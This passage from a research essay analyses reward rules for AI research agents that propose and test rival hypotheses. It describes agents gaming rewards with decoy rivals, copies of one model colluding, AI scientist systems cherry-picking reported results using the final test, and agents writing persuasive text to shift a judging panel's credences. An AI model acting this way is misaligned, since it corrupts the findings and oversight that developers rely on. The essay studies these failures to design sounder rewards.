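*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) counts it as an advantage for AI in science that nature doesn't try to deceive the experimenter. A second agent with a stake in the result might try to. If it earns one unit whenever its rival survives, it does best by writing a rival that the experiment can't refute. For example, the rival "Run-off from farms and from the roads beside them" makes nearly the same predictions as the favoured hypothesis, so almost any result that leaves one unrefuted will leave the other unrefuted too.

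One remedy is to reward the second agent for forecasting better than the favoured hypothesis does. Before the test, the experimenter states the probability f of each result according to the favoured hypothesis, and the second agent states its own probability g. If the result is y, the second agent receives

log₂ [g(y) / f(y)]

and the same amount comes out of the experimenter's reward. If the right probabilities are r, the second agent's average payment is

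KL(r‖f) − KL(r‖g)

The second agent's score is the error in the favoured hypothesis's forecast minus the error in the agent's own forecast. A near-copy of the favoured hypothesis makes the same forecast, so it scores zero.

Suppose the favoured hypothesis gives a 5% chance that the dissections will turn up many parasites, and the parasite hypothesis gives a 90% chance. A second agent that states a credence of 0.4 in the parasite hypothesis is forecasting a 39% chance of many parasites. It wins 2.96 bits if they turn up and loses 0.64 bits if they don't.

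| What the second agent submits | Average payment if survival earns 1 | Average payment for the better forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The parasite, knowing the subsample (true credence 0.02) | 0.07 | −0.4 bits |
| The parasite, honestly (true credence 0.4) | 0.39 | 0.8 bits |
| A near-copy of the favoured hypothesis | 0.93 | 0 |

The forecast payment gives the right order and doesn't use a judge, because the second agent backs its rival with its own credence. But it doesn't fully solve the problem of private data. If only the experimenter has seen the subsample, an honest second agent will still bet on the parasite and lose an average of 0.4 bits to the experimenter. That is less than the 0.97 bits the experimenter could collect from a credulous judge, and a second agent that keeps losing such bets will learn to demand the data before betting.

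Collusion is a greater danger when neither agent's reward is taken from the other's. Suppose the experimenter is rewarded for expected information gain before the experiment is run, and the second agent receives one unit for each rival that survives. Both can then gain from a plausible rival and an experiment that looks decisive but can't refute anything. If the agents are copies of one model and the developer trains it on the sum of their rewards, training will favour this outcome even if the agents never agree to it. If each unit one agent gains is taken from the other, the rewards sum to zero and the agents can't gain jointly by colluding. But the developer must then train each role on its own reward, because a sum that is always zero provides no training signal.

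Using models from different companies would make collusion harder, but Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured correlated errors that suggest such models may still share blind spots. The developer would also need to keep the two agents' files separate. In early runs of Albert, the AI scientist that ARIA built, agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes looked through previous attempts instead of running new experiments.

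No published study seems to have trained agents on payments like these, though many recent systems divide the work among agents. *OPTScientist* (2026), which searches for better ways to train language models, has a Theorist that proposes hypotheses and a Reviewer that scores the resulting programs. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) describes a similar separation of generating, criticising and ranking in Google's AI co-scientist. But agents with different roles can still have the same interests, especially when they are all copies of one model. Murphy also points out that in systems like the co-scientist, a language model's judgement still decides which hypotheses win, without explicit credences in the competing explanations. According to *HypoEvolve* (2026), it is still unclear how the way agents collaborate affects the hypotheses they produce.

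### Letting each theory have its own advocate

Human scientists have a similar arrangement, called adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of opposing theories design a test together. A 1988 paper by Latham, Erez and Locke, for example, describes crucial experiments that the two sides designed jointly to settle a dispute about goal setting. Each side speaks for its own theory, so neither can substitute a weak version of the other's.

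Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) tried this with language models in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*. Each agent represents one theory of how people sort things into categories and has computer models that implement it. The agents see where the models' predictions differ and suggest experiments that should distinguish their own theory from the others. The system then picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain, so an agent can't simply choose the test that favours its own theory. After the result, the system updates the probability of each theory, and the agents criticise one another and revise their models.

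Simulated participants followed one of the three theories, and the system had to work out which. It always succeeded when no responses were random. As noise was added, it identified one theory at every level tested, up to 40% random responses, and another at every level except the highest. It identified the third, RULEX, only when at most 10% of responses were random. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the program that turned theories into models was better at writing models for the other two. A true theory can therefore lose because its models are badly written, and so look like a decoy even though nobody intended one.

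*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests theories on people. It starts with two theories of how people choose between products that several experts have rated. Agents design experiments for which the theories make different predictions, and choose in advance a measure on which one theory should do better than the other. The system recruits participants online, and another agent then revises or replaces the theory that did worse. Over five rounds with 250 people, the prediction error of the best theory fell from 0.093 to 0.0097.

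In both final theories, but in neither starting theory, people stretch or compress the experts' stated reliability instead of using it directly. One final theory also blended two older strategies in adjustable proportions. Some convergence is welcome, because both theories had to fit all the data so far and may both have been approaching the truth. But when rivals are similar, the next experiment has fewer differences to test. The agents in these two studies followed prompts and received no reward for winning, so they had less reason to blend or imitate than a trained advocate would have.

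An advocate who controls the analysis can do more damage. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey. They asked one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no link. Both succeeded, using defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for. The first reported that symptom scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second found essentially no change (p = 0.855).

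The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06 per 10 units, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's null result came from an analysis too imprecise to detect the effect the first agent reported. An agent rewarded for surviving rivals would have an incentive to choose such an analysis, so the developer should specify the analysis before either side sees the data.

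### When the party with a stake picks the comparison

The third view assumes that a researcher who can choose the rivals will choose weak ones. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI scientist systems for a similar tendency. They invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about strings of coloured shapes, and built 20 test sets for it, from very easy to very hard. The test sets had random names, and the systems could see only the best previous score on each. Luo and colleagues then asked each system to pick four test sets to evaluate its own new method.

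The AI Scientist v2 chose test sets from the easiest group 47.1% of the time when it could see the previous scores and 18.0% of the time when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four test sets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. Neither system seems to have been looking for easy wins, because previous scores on easy test sets are high and leave a new method little room to beat them, and neither system favoured the test sets on which its own method did well.

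The systems' behavior looked more like self-interest when they chose which results to report. Luo and colleagues took five finished projects at a time, ranked from best to worst, and reversed their scores on the final test while leaving the training and validation scores alone. With the real scores, The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst project. After the reversal, it picked that project 49.0% of the time because the project now had the best final score. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems let the final test influence their choice, which inflates the reported results much as keeping the best of many drafts inflates a judge's scores.

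These problems were hard to detect afterwards. A language model that read only the finished paper spotted them with 51.4% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it reached 74.0% but wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. So it seems safer to take the choice away from the agent than to look for signs of abuse later. But nobody had trained either system to win comparisons, so the audit can't show what such training would do.

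Drug companies have had that incentive for decades. Heres, Davis and colleagues collected trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another (*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, 2006). Two doctors read the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials with the drugs' names and doses hidden. The result favoured the sponsor's drug in 27 of them, so trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid.

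Some sponsors had given the competing drug at a questionable dose. Studies in the mid-1990s had suggested 4 to 8 mg of risperidone a day, with more side effects and no extra benefit above that, yet several later trials allowed up to 12 mg. Others capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded the most effective dose of 20 mg. A competing drug given at such a dose closely resembles a decoy rival. Doctors take the drug seriously, so beating it looks impressive, but the sponsor has reason to expect it to do badly at that dose. Heres and colleagues stress that most of the biases were subtle and that they can't prove any of them changed a result. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone did, and risperidone more than quetiapine, so the pooled results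 didn't form the circle described in the earlier title.

Fries and Krishnan (2004), in *Equipoise, design bias, and randomized controlled trials*, found an even more lopsided record at a 2001 rheumatology conference, where all 45 company-funded trials favoured the sponsor's drug. In 32 of them, at least one group received a placebo, which earlier studies had probably already shown to be worse. Such a placebo is closer to a strawman than to a decoy. Fries and Krishnan think unpublished failures explain at most part of the result. They mainly blame "design bias", in which a sponsor that has already looked at extensive early data, as the frog agent had looked at its data, designs a trial that will probably succeed.

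The trials were generally well run, most had academic authors, and the sponsors had designed them to satisfy the American drug regulator. This supports the third view over the first, because careful review of each trial did not stop sponsors from choosing comparisons they could expect to win. Fries and Krishnan also cite a study of trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, which found that publicly funded trials were generally in equipoise, while 74% of commercial trials favoured the new drug. Equipoise means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Strict equipoise is a credence of 0.5, which is also where a decisive test yields the most information.

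Fries and Krishnan partly defend design bias. They argue that early studies weed out weak drugs, so fewer patients receive something useless or toxic, and that a company won't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a trial it expects to lose. Schimetta, Poelz and colleagues (2004), in *Equipoise, design bias and randomized controlled trials*, replied that companies can't afford to risk losing such a trial, but that their trials still help medical progress. *Ethics of randomised controlled trials* (2004) also replied, objecting that sponsors often care about different outcomes from patients and doctors, so their trials can miss what working doctors are unsure about.

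The defence doesn't carry over well to a research agent. A late drug trial is needed to convince a regulator and measure side effects, so it can be worth running even when everyone can guess the winner. A credence-weighted reward is supposed to be given only for information. The agent should still use its early data to drop bad ideas, but it shouldn't then be rewarded for refuting them again in public.

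### Hypotheses that nobody put on the list

The main objection to having someone else write the rivals is that they may leave out the one that matters. The agent has read the literature and watched the experiments, so it may think of an explanation that no fixed list contains. If every rival on the developer's list is a kind of pollution, the agent gets no reward for looking inside the frogs.

Kriz and colleagues measured how much training on a narrow list can hurt performance. They trained one model with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals, then asked both to guess animals of all kinds. "Is it a mammal?" is an excellent question when the animal could be of any kind, but it gives no information when every animal on the list is a mammal. The mammals-only model identified 16.7% of the animals, compared with 41.3% for the other model, and its questions yielded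 an average of 0.35 bits of information rather than 0.48. On animals other than mammals, it did worse than a model with no training. Even on mammals, it did worse than the model trained on varied animals.

Breadth therefore seems to matter more than closeness to the target. A longer list helps less consistently. Doubling the varied list to 200 animals raised the success rate by only two points on animals, but from 28.0% to 40.7% on plants, which were never on the list.

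The effect on plants suggests a partial answer to the objection. A training list needn't contain the truth about every later problem if it teaches the agent to ask good questions. Kriz and colleagues also trained models on medical versions of the game, each with a list of 50 diseases, and tested them on MediQ, a simulated consultation. The model asked five questions, GPT-5 answered as the patient, and another copy of GPT-5 made the diagnosis. On 95 skin cases whose diagnoses were not on the training list, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7%. On 92 cases from other specialties, it rose from 84.8% to 90.2%. The combined gain is only nine correct diagnoses in 187 cases, so it could partly be luck, but it is in the same direction as the result on plants.

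Letting the agent write its own hypotheses doesn't guarantee good coverage either. ARIA's agents could propose any explanation for what they saw in five invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules. In three of them, no model found all the rules, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) chooses experiments to separate hypotheses that a language model keeps revising. It recovered the hidden mechanisms with fewer experiments than earlier methods, but its results still depend on the quality of those hypotheses. Jagadish and colleagues' system recovered familiar decision strategies in five rounds but needed 20 to get close to odd ones, such as going against the majority of the experts. A language model used as the outside author will probably favor familiar ideas too.

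A developer could combine the two sources by letting the agent add rivals to the list but not rewarding it for refuting its own additions. The agent would then gain nothing from decoys, but it would also have no reason to add any rival, least of all one that might defeat its favoured hypothesis. Two research agents could instead test each other's rivals, but each would gain if both wrote easy ones. The forecast reward doesn't help with a lone agent either, because an agent betting against itself wins exactly as much as it loses. To learn of rivals that only the agent can think of, the developer has to reward the agent for something other than refuting them.

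## Fourth view: pay for confirmed claims instead of refuted rivals

The frog agent that has seen the subsample knows something useful: the parasite is probably not the cause. Credence-weighted rewards encourage it to keep quiet about this until the dissections are done. On the fourth view, the developer should buy the knowledge openly. The agent states a claim, someone else checks it, and the agent earns

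T − q

where T is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and q is the credence that other models gave the claim beforehand. An agent with a credence of p expects to earn p − q.

If the agent claims that the parasite is the cause, it expects to lose 0.38, because its own credence in that claim is 0.02 and the other models' is 0.4. If it claims that the parasite is not the cause, it expects to gain 0.38, because the credences are then 0.98 and 0.6. That is almost as much as the decoy earned under linear weighting, but the agent now earns it by reporting what it believes.

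The idea is older than language models. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed that scientists stake their reputations on claims in a kind of betting market, because academic institutions tend to reward being popular more than being right.

The table compares this rule with the earlier ones, using a decisive test and the same simplifications as before. (All sums in this section without a named source are worked illustrations.)

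| Payment rule | Strawman (q = 0.02, p = 0.02) | Decoy (q = 0.4, p = 0.02) | Honest rival (q = 0.4, p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per refuted rival | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Linear weighting | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Expected information gain | 0.14 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Belief shift | 0.14 bits | 0.75 bits | 0.97 bits |
| T − q, claiming the rival is true | 0 | −0.38 | 0 |
| T − q, claiming the rival is false | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

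Strawmen earn no reward, because everyone already agrees they are false. The agent and the other models both give the honest rival a probability of 0.4, so neither the claim that it is true nor the claim that it is false has a positive expected reward. The average reward is therefore zero for a fair test of an open question, which is the experiment the developer wanted to encourage.

A change in timing would help. Suppose the other models fix their credences first, the agent then runs its experiment, and only afterwards does it choose a claim. After a decisive test it can always choose the true one, so it expects

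p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

This comes to 0.48 for the honest rival and 0.40 for the decoy. But the agent could have earned 0.38 for the decoy without dissecting anything, so the test adds only 0.02, whereas for the honest rival it adds the full 0.48. The agent now has a reason to spend its laboratory time on open questions. However, its own result can't also settle T, because the agent could then profit from a sham test, so someone else has to find out whether the claim is true.

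### Claims that a table can settle

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) avoids that cost by using tables that already contain the answers. NAS-Bench-201, a public table, gives the accuracy of 15,625 small neural networks on three image datasets. The networks differ only in which of five operations is on each of six connections. Each hypothesis is that changing one connection helps more, or less, when another connection has a certain operation. Of the 1,740 such claims, 198 are true by the study's definition, which requires a difference of at least 2 percentage points in the stated direction on all three datasets. A second table, HPOBench, covers the settings used to train another kind of network and yields 296 claims, of which 41 are true.

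The panel consisted of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, leaving out whichever model was writing the claims. Its members rated every possible claim without seeing what the writer had proposed. Yang and Shi then calibrated the panel's average against the whole table. With π for the calibrated credence, the excess-truth score of a run is

R = Σ (T − π)

summed over the run's distinct claims. If a run makes ten claims that the panel puts at 0.6 each, and eight are true, it scores 2. This is the payment rule above, added up over a list.

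In the baseline, Sonnet wrote ten claims in one go. In the alternative, it drafted 30 and then, in a separate call, kept ten. It was told to keep claims that it considered at least 55% likely to be true but expected other models to rate below 50%. Over 24 runs of each, the average score per run was 1.10 for the baseline and 2.87 for the alternative, and the share of true claims rose slightly, from 79% to 83%. The choice of claims mattered more than the extra drafts, since ten claims picked at random from the same drafts scored only 1.32 on average. Keeping the ten that looked most likely to be true gave no gain over the baseline.

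So instructions can steer a language model towards claims that other models doubt and that turn out to be true, even if it gets no feedback while it works. An agent rewarded by this rule should also favour such claims, though nobody trained Sonnet on the score. Another model wrote Sonnet's instructions during an automated search for better procedures, which used an earlier version of the score.

The gain is less certain than 24 runs would normally make it, because the same claims kept coming up. The 240 claims Sonnet kept include only 93 different ones, and without the ten that contributed most, the gain over the baseline falls to 0.07. Yang and Shi give a 90% interval for the gain of 1.30 to 2.25 if only the runs are treated as a sample, and 0.38 to 3.30 if the claims are too. In the second case, the gain is no longer clearly above zero when it is measured with Sonnet's own separate ratings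 instead of the panel's.

Near misses are another complication. Of the 1.77, 1.04 is credit for true claims and 0.73 comes from avoiding false claims that the panel expected to be true. Most of those false claims missed the threshold narrowly. The largest contribution came from a claim that the baseline often made and the panel rated at 0.97. The difference was in the stated direction on all three collections, but on one it fell 0.07 points short of the required 2. Leaving out that claim improves a run's score by almost a full point but is little evidence of insight.

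Sonnet also may not have followed its instructions. When asked separately, it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had discarded. The confirmed result concerns one model and one table. When Yang and Shi applied the same selection rule to claims by GPT-6 Astra, the rule beat choosing the most likely claims on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench.

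The study also gives some evidence that the score rewards useful experiments. Before making its claims, GPT-6 Astra read the results of 100 low-compute experiments it had designed, and it scored about 1.4 more per run on both tables than when the results were shuffled. But on HPOBench it did about as well when it drafted 40 claims without experiments. On NAS-Bench-201, experiments cut Sonnet's share of true claims from 79% to 45%, apparently because it relied on unrepresentative results.

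### What happened when a judge set the target

Yang and Shi also ran the automated search with Claude Opus as the judge, looking for the procedure whose claims it rated highest for novelty and quality. The winning procedure banned the two kinds of claim that were most often true, because experts would find them obvious. It also asked for claims on which an expert might bet either way, with an explanation of why the opposite was plausible too.

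The judge's ratings rose in all five comparisons that used them, but the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68% for every model on both tables. GPT-6 Astra's share on NAS-Bench-201 fell from 69% to 26%. The ban on obvious claims explains part of the drop. On HPOBench, though, 35 to 43% of the claims were true, compared with 80 to 96% of the baseline's claims of the same kind.

This comes close to producing decoys, since the procedure generated hypotheses that looked like open questions and mostly failed. But the judge rated novelty and quality rather than giving a credence, and nobody rewarded the writer for refutations. The search changed the written instructions, not the model's weights. Because this was one procedure from one search, it shows that tuning for a judge can do this much damage, but not how often it does.

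The excess-truth score would not always have revealed the problem. It fell in four of the six comparisons, but for Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra on NAS-Bench-201 it rose by 0.88 and 1.04, even though most of their claims were false. A false claim lowers the score only by the probability the panel gave it. If the panel gives a claim a probability of 0.1, the agent loses 0.1 if the claim is false and gains 0.9 if it is true, so it can submit many claims the panel thinks unlikely and lose little. Yang and Shi therefore count a higher score as an improvement only if the share of true claims is at least 80% of the baseline's. A developer would need a similar minimum in the reward.

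An earlier version of their score had a flaw that matters for any rule that lets the agent claim the opposite. They had asked the panel only how likely an effect was to be higher under some condition, and treated the remaining probability as the credence that it was lower. But the panel mostly expected no consistent difference, and the probability of that was counted as credence in "lower" too. As a result, no true "lower" claim could count as surprising, although more than half of the true claims were "lower" claims. Models that ran experiments seemed to improve, largely because they had shifted towards "higher" claims. This false gain passed three rounds of pre-registered tests before an outside audit found the flaw. In the frog example, the 0.6 that remains after "the parasite causes deformities" mostly covers "the parasite makes no difference", so scoring the claim "the parasite prevents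 deformities" requires a separate credence for it.

### Who finds out what is true

Research questions seldom come with a table of answers. Before the developer can reward the agent for saying that the parasite is not the cause, somebody has to establish that it isn't, which may mean dissecting the several hundred frogs after all. The developer can avoid most of that work by checking one claim in ten, chosen at random after the agent has committed to its claims, and multiplying the reward for that claim by ten. The average reward stays the same, but individual rewards are noisier, so training needs more claims.

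Where data already exist, the developer can hold some back for testing. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gives agents monthly investment returns and eight unnamed series that might predict them. Each agent records a conclusion before it looks at the data, does its analysis, and then gives one of three verdicts: its forecasting model will beat the historical average, the model won't beat it, or there was nothing to find. A separate program tests the model on 360 later observations that the agent can't access, even when the verdict is pessimistic. Ponds that the agent has never visited could be used in the same way to test a claim that deformities are more common near farms. Showing that run-off causes the deformities would take an experiment.

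Counting the agent's own analysis as confirmation would reward false claims, though the temptation to do so will be strong because it adds no expense. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may try many tests, measures or random seeds and report the one that passes, and that a typical system keeps no record of the others. Suppose each analysis of a false claim has a 5% chance of seeming to confirm it. With 20 independent analyses, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the panel gave the claim a probability of 0.1, the agent expects to earn 0.54 for a false claim, more than any decoy in the table earns under linear weighting.

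Agents don't always behave like this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that a review of all the code and model calls from two research projects found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents began with marketable claims and replaced them with negative ones, although seven of eleven respondents had expected them to cherry-pick or hunt for significance. Two projects can't show how agents would behave if they were trained on a reward for confirmed claims.

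Even with an independent check, the agent still words the claim. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose small experiments based on recent papers about language technology, each with a numerical threshold for success. Separate agents ran the experiments. In one case four proposals tested the same idea, and all three reviewers thought that all four results supported it. The three proposals with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, and the one with a threshold of 8 failed. An agent rewarded for confirmations would learn to set lower thresholds. That does no harm if the panel gives its credence for the exact threshold, because an easy target then has a high q and brings little reward. But the agent could easily exploit a panel that judged only the general idea.

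### Negative results

A reward for confirmed claims could discourage agents from reporting that something doesn't work. T − q can avoid this if the developer lets agents claim that there is no effect, because that claim, if confirmed, gets a high reward when the panel expected an effect. Yang and Shi paired each of 30 changes to a network with each of 29 conditions, which makes 870 questions. The answer to 672 of them was "no consistent difference", but their models could not get any reward for giving that answer.

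Kanke found that when a sound experiment missed its threshold, the reviewers still considered the evidence informative about half the time. In those cases, an agent that had staked its reward on passing would have lost q for running a useful experiment.

According to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), AI scientists that learn from a literature without its null results may add to the omission faster than anyone can correct it. A panel of language models has been trained on the same literature, so it probably overrates ideas whose failures nobody published. This favours the fourth view, because an agent that finds and reports such a failure would earn more the more the panel had overrated the idea. But a null result that everyone expected would still earn almost nothing, even though somebody may need it on record. Fa and Culjak want research agents to focus on experiments that could falsify a hypothesis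 rather than on publishable positive findings. The original reward for refuting rivals was meant to encourage the same thing.

### Truths that nobody needed

The panel can also be wrong about things that don't matter. Suppose the agent weighs the frogs in one pond and claims that the heaviest is female. The panel has no idea and says 0.5, so the agent earns 0.5. That is slightly more than the 0.48 it would earn for settling whether a parasite causes the deformities, and the agent can make many more claims like this by weighing other frogs.

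Yang and Shi measured how much the score depends on what the panel knows. The same claims, which Opus wrote without running experiments, scored 5.15 per run on NAS-Bench-201 when Haiku alone was the panel and 1.03 when GPT-6 Astra was. Both tables are public, so some of the models may have remembered results, and a model that remembers more than its panel is rewarded for it.

Training would probably make this worse. When Yang and Shi picked the drafts that the panel thought least likely, the score rose from Sonnet's 2.87 to 3.42, but the share of chosen claims that were true fell from 83% to 66%. Sonnet had no access to the panel's ratings, but an agent in training could gradually infer them from its rewards.

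The nearest experiment that involved training comes from mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to write theorems and another to prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. The writer got more reward for theorems that the prover could prove only occasionally, and none for those it never proved. After long training on this reward alone, over 80% of the theorems had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long as those in the original problems. Every rewarded theorem was true, but these theorems were of little use, since the prover had more of them to practise on yet solved fewer of the problems it was meant to learn.

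Bailey and colleagues prevented the drift by adding a third copy of the model, which scored each theorem for relevance and clarity. By their estimate, this raised the share of target problems the system would eventually solve from 65.5% to 67.1%. The reward was for difficulty, not a panel's disbelief, but the lesson probably carries over: an agent can produce worthless truths even when truth is checked perfectly. The remedy puts a language-model judge back into the reward, this time to judge whether a claim is worth making. Their judge worked, and theorems stayed a normal length throughout the run, but they had first revised its instructions by hand to catch the flaws they saw.

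Hanson avoids the problem by having funders choose the questions people bet on. That would keep the agent from skewing the choice, but, like a fixed list, the funders' questions may leave out the right one.

### Scoring the agent's own forecast

Instead of asking the agent to pick a side, the developer can ask for its credence and score that. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and it is proper if forecasters can't do better on average than by stating the credence they really hold. The Brier score is an example. If the agent's credence is p and it states f, its expected penalty is

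p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

which is smallest when f equals p. The agent that has seen the subsample does best by stating 0.02 for the parasite, and once it has stated that, nobody would mistake the parasite for a serious rival.

Used alone, though, this payment again rewards agents for choosing strawmen. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.02 for a strawman and 0.24 for an open question, so an agent that chooses its own questions will choose trivial ones. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that forecasters in human tournaments who want a good average Brier score should skip any question more uncertain than those in their current record, even if they know the exact probability.

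The developer can remove that incentive by rewarding the agent only for improving on the panel's forecast. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes such a rule for betting markets, where a trader who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from q to f receives an amount proportional to log(f/q). If q is the panel's forecast, an agent that states its true credence p expects a reward of KL(p‖q) bits, which is zero when it agrees with the panel. If it runs a decisive test before forecasting, it expects H(p) + KL(p‖q) bits.

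| Agent's expected payment | Strawman | Decoy | Honest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a test | 0 | 0.61 bits | 0 |
| Forecast after a decisive test | 0.14 bits | 0.75 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Added by the test | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.97 bits |

The middle row is the same as the belief-shift reward, but the agent can collect 0.61 of the decoy's 0.75 bits just by saying what it knows, and the dissections add only 0.14. If running experiments also reduces the agent's reward, it will drop the dissections and test the honest rival. Nobody seems to have trained a research agent this way. The argument assumes a decisive test, a credence that the panel fixed in advance, and someone else to establish the truth.

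The forecast must not also be used to calculate another reward. If the developer used the agent's stated credence to calculate expected information gain, stating 0.4 for the parasite instead of 0.02 would raise that reward by 0.83 bits and the Brier penalty by only 0.14. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) safely combines a reward for a correct answer with one for accurately stated confidence because the reward for correctness doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

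Training on proper scores works when someone else sets the questions. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were known. On 965 new questions, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the logarithmic score. With one of the other four rules it fell only to 0.095, so a proper rule can still teach calibration poorly. During training, they compared each forecast only with others on the same question, so easy questions gave no advantage. They also left out a common step that rescales rewards by their spread, because it could have distorted the incentive to be honest. A research agent that picks its own questions wouldn't have the protection against easy questions.

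The payment also depends on the agent knowing more than the panel. Kanke tested something close to this by asking each model to forecast the results of the experiments it had proposed. The forecasts were better than a base rate but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals. Being able to read the paper's code and search the literature didn't noticeably help the proposing agents. Agents like these would earn almost nothing for a forecast against a panel that included their own model. They would also have little to build a decoy on, because they had no private results like the frog subsample before any experiment ran.

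Because the payment grows with the panel's error, an agent can also gain by causing the error. Suppose the panel would give the parasite a probability of 0.1, but a persuasive write-up by the agent raises that to 0.4. If the agent then claims that the parasite is not the cause, its expected payment under T − q is 0.38 instead of 0.08. Sempere and Lawsen describe a possible human case from a betting site. In 2017 an obscure pollster published a survey that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting senator from Michigan, and the price of a bet on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Anyone who knew the poll was worthless could have bought the bet at the lower price. The pollster denied having that motive, and a political scientist who looked into it thought mischief was a more likely motive.

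An agent that forecasts repeatedly could mislead the panel with its forecasts. According to *The Structure of Signals* (2012), whether such a bluff is profitable in a betting market depends on how the traders' information is related. It isn't profitable in a model where the traders' clues are independent once the outcome is known, but it can be when the clues are independent before the outcome is known and worth more together than separately.

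Yang and Shi avoided this problem because their panel rated all the possible claims without reading anything the writer had produced. A panel can't do that for hypotheses in open-ended research, but it could read each hypothesis as a single, neutrally worded sentence. That would remove the persuasive write-up, but anything the agent published earlier could still influence the panel. The agent would also earn the same payment for correcting a mistaken belief whether the panel had always held it or had learned it from the agent.

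## Telling a planted rival from a common mistake worth refuting

A panel that has always believed in the parasite learns something when the agent refutes it. But if the panel believes in it only because the agent wrote a persuasive page about it, the refutation just returns the panel to its original view. The credence falls from 0.4 to about zero in both cases, so a reward calculated from those two numbers is the same.

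The choice among the four views depends partly on which case is more common. If agents mostly refute mistakes the judge already held, the developer gets some value for its money and can correct the judge gradually. If the agents' own writing produces most of the mistakes, the money is wasted, and the case for an outside author or a different reward is stronger.

### A service or an exploit

Researchers value refuting common beliefs. Murray Davis, a sociologist, argued in *That's Interesting!* that people notice a new theory only when it denies something they take for granted. *Predict science to improve science* (2019) recommends collecting experts' predictions before a study, partly because a null result is more informative if it overturns what experts expected. An agent that looks for the judge's false beliefs could be doing similar work, especially if people share those beliefs.

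AutoDiscovery offers some evidence that they do. Agarwal and colleagues found that people shared the model's surprise about equally often whether they knew the subject well (62%) or only a little (64%). But the raters judged hypotheses in the system's own words, so the wording may have misled both them and the model. They may instead have already held the same mistaken belief, which seems more likely here because nobody had trained the system to write misleading sentences. That would be less safe to assume of an agent trained on a credence-weighted reward.

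The counterargument is that the frog agent's dissections used laboratory time that an open question needed. A mistake is also worth correcting only once, so Agarwal and colleagues later gave AutoDiscovery's judge a memory.

One way to tell a planted rival from a common mistake is to check whether the judge held the belief before the agent wrote the rival. If so, the belief is worth refuting, but not if the agent's wording created it.

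The difference shows up in how far the judge's belief travels. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and the uncertainty of a belief π as π(1 − π). They prove that for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. (The applications to rivals here and below are worked illustrations.)

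- If the judge already gives the parasite 0.4, its uncertainty is 0.24. A decisive refutation produces movement of 0.16 and a confirmation 0.36. If 0.4 is the right credence, the average is 0.24, as it should be.
- If the judge starts at 0.02, rises to 0.4 on reading the agent's text and falls to zero after the test, the movement is 0.30. The uncertainty removed is only 0.02, about a fifteenth as much.

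Under Bayes' rule, a belief that starts at 0.02 can reach 0.4 at most one time in 20. If an agent's rivals regularly rise that far, the agent's text is changing the judge's beliefs without informing it. A small excess of movement means little, since Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than Bayes' rule predicts among several thousand people forecasting geopolitical events. They suggest using the test for excess movement only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about ten planted rivals.

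The criterion has exceptions, because refuting a belief that nobody holds yet can be useful. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* recommends warning people about misinformation before they encounter it. But that advice assumes someone else will spread the falsehood, whereas a planted rival would have misled nobody if the agent hadn't proposed it.

Original hypotheses are a harder case, because the judge can't have believed something it had never considered. For these, the criterion must be how much credence the judge would give the bare claim, using only what it already knows. Otherwise the developer would refuse to pay for testing any new idea.

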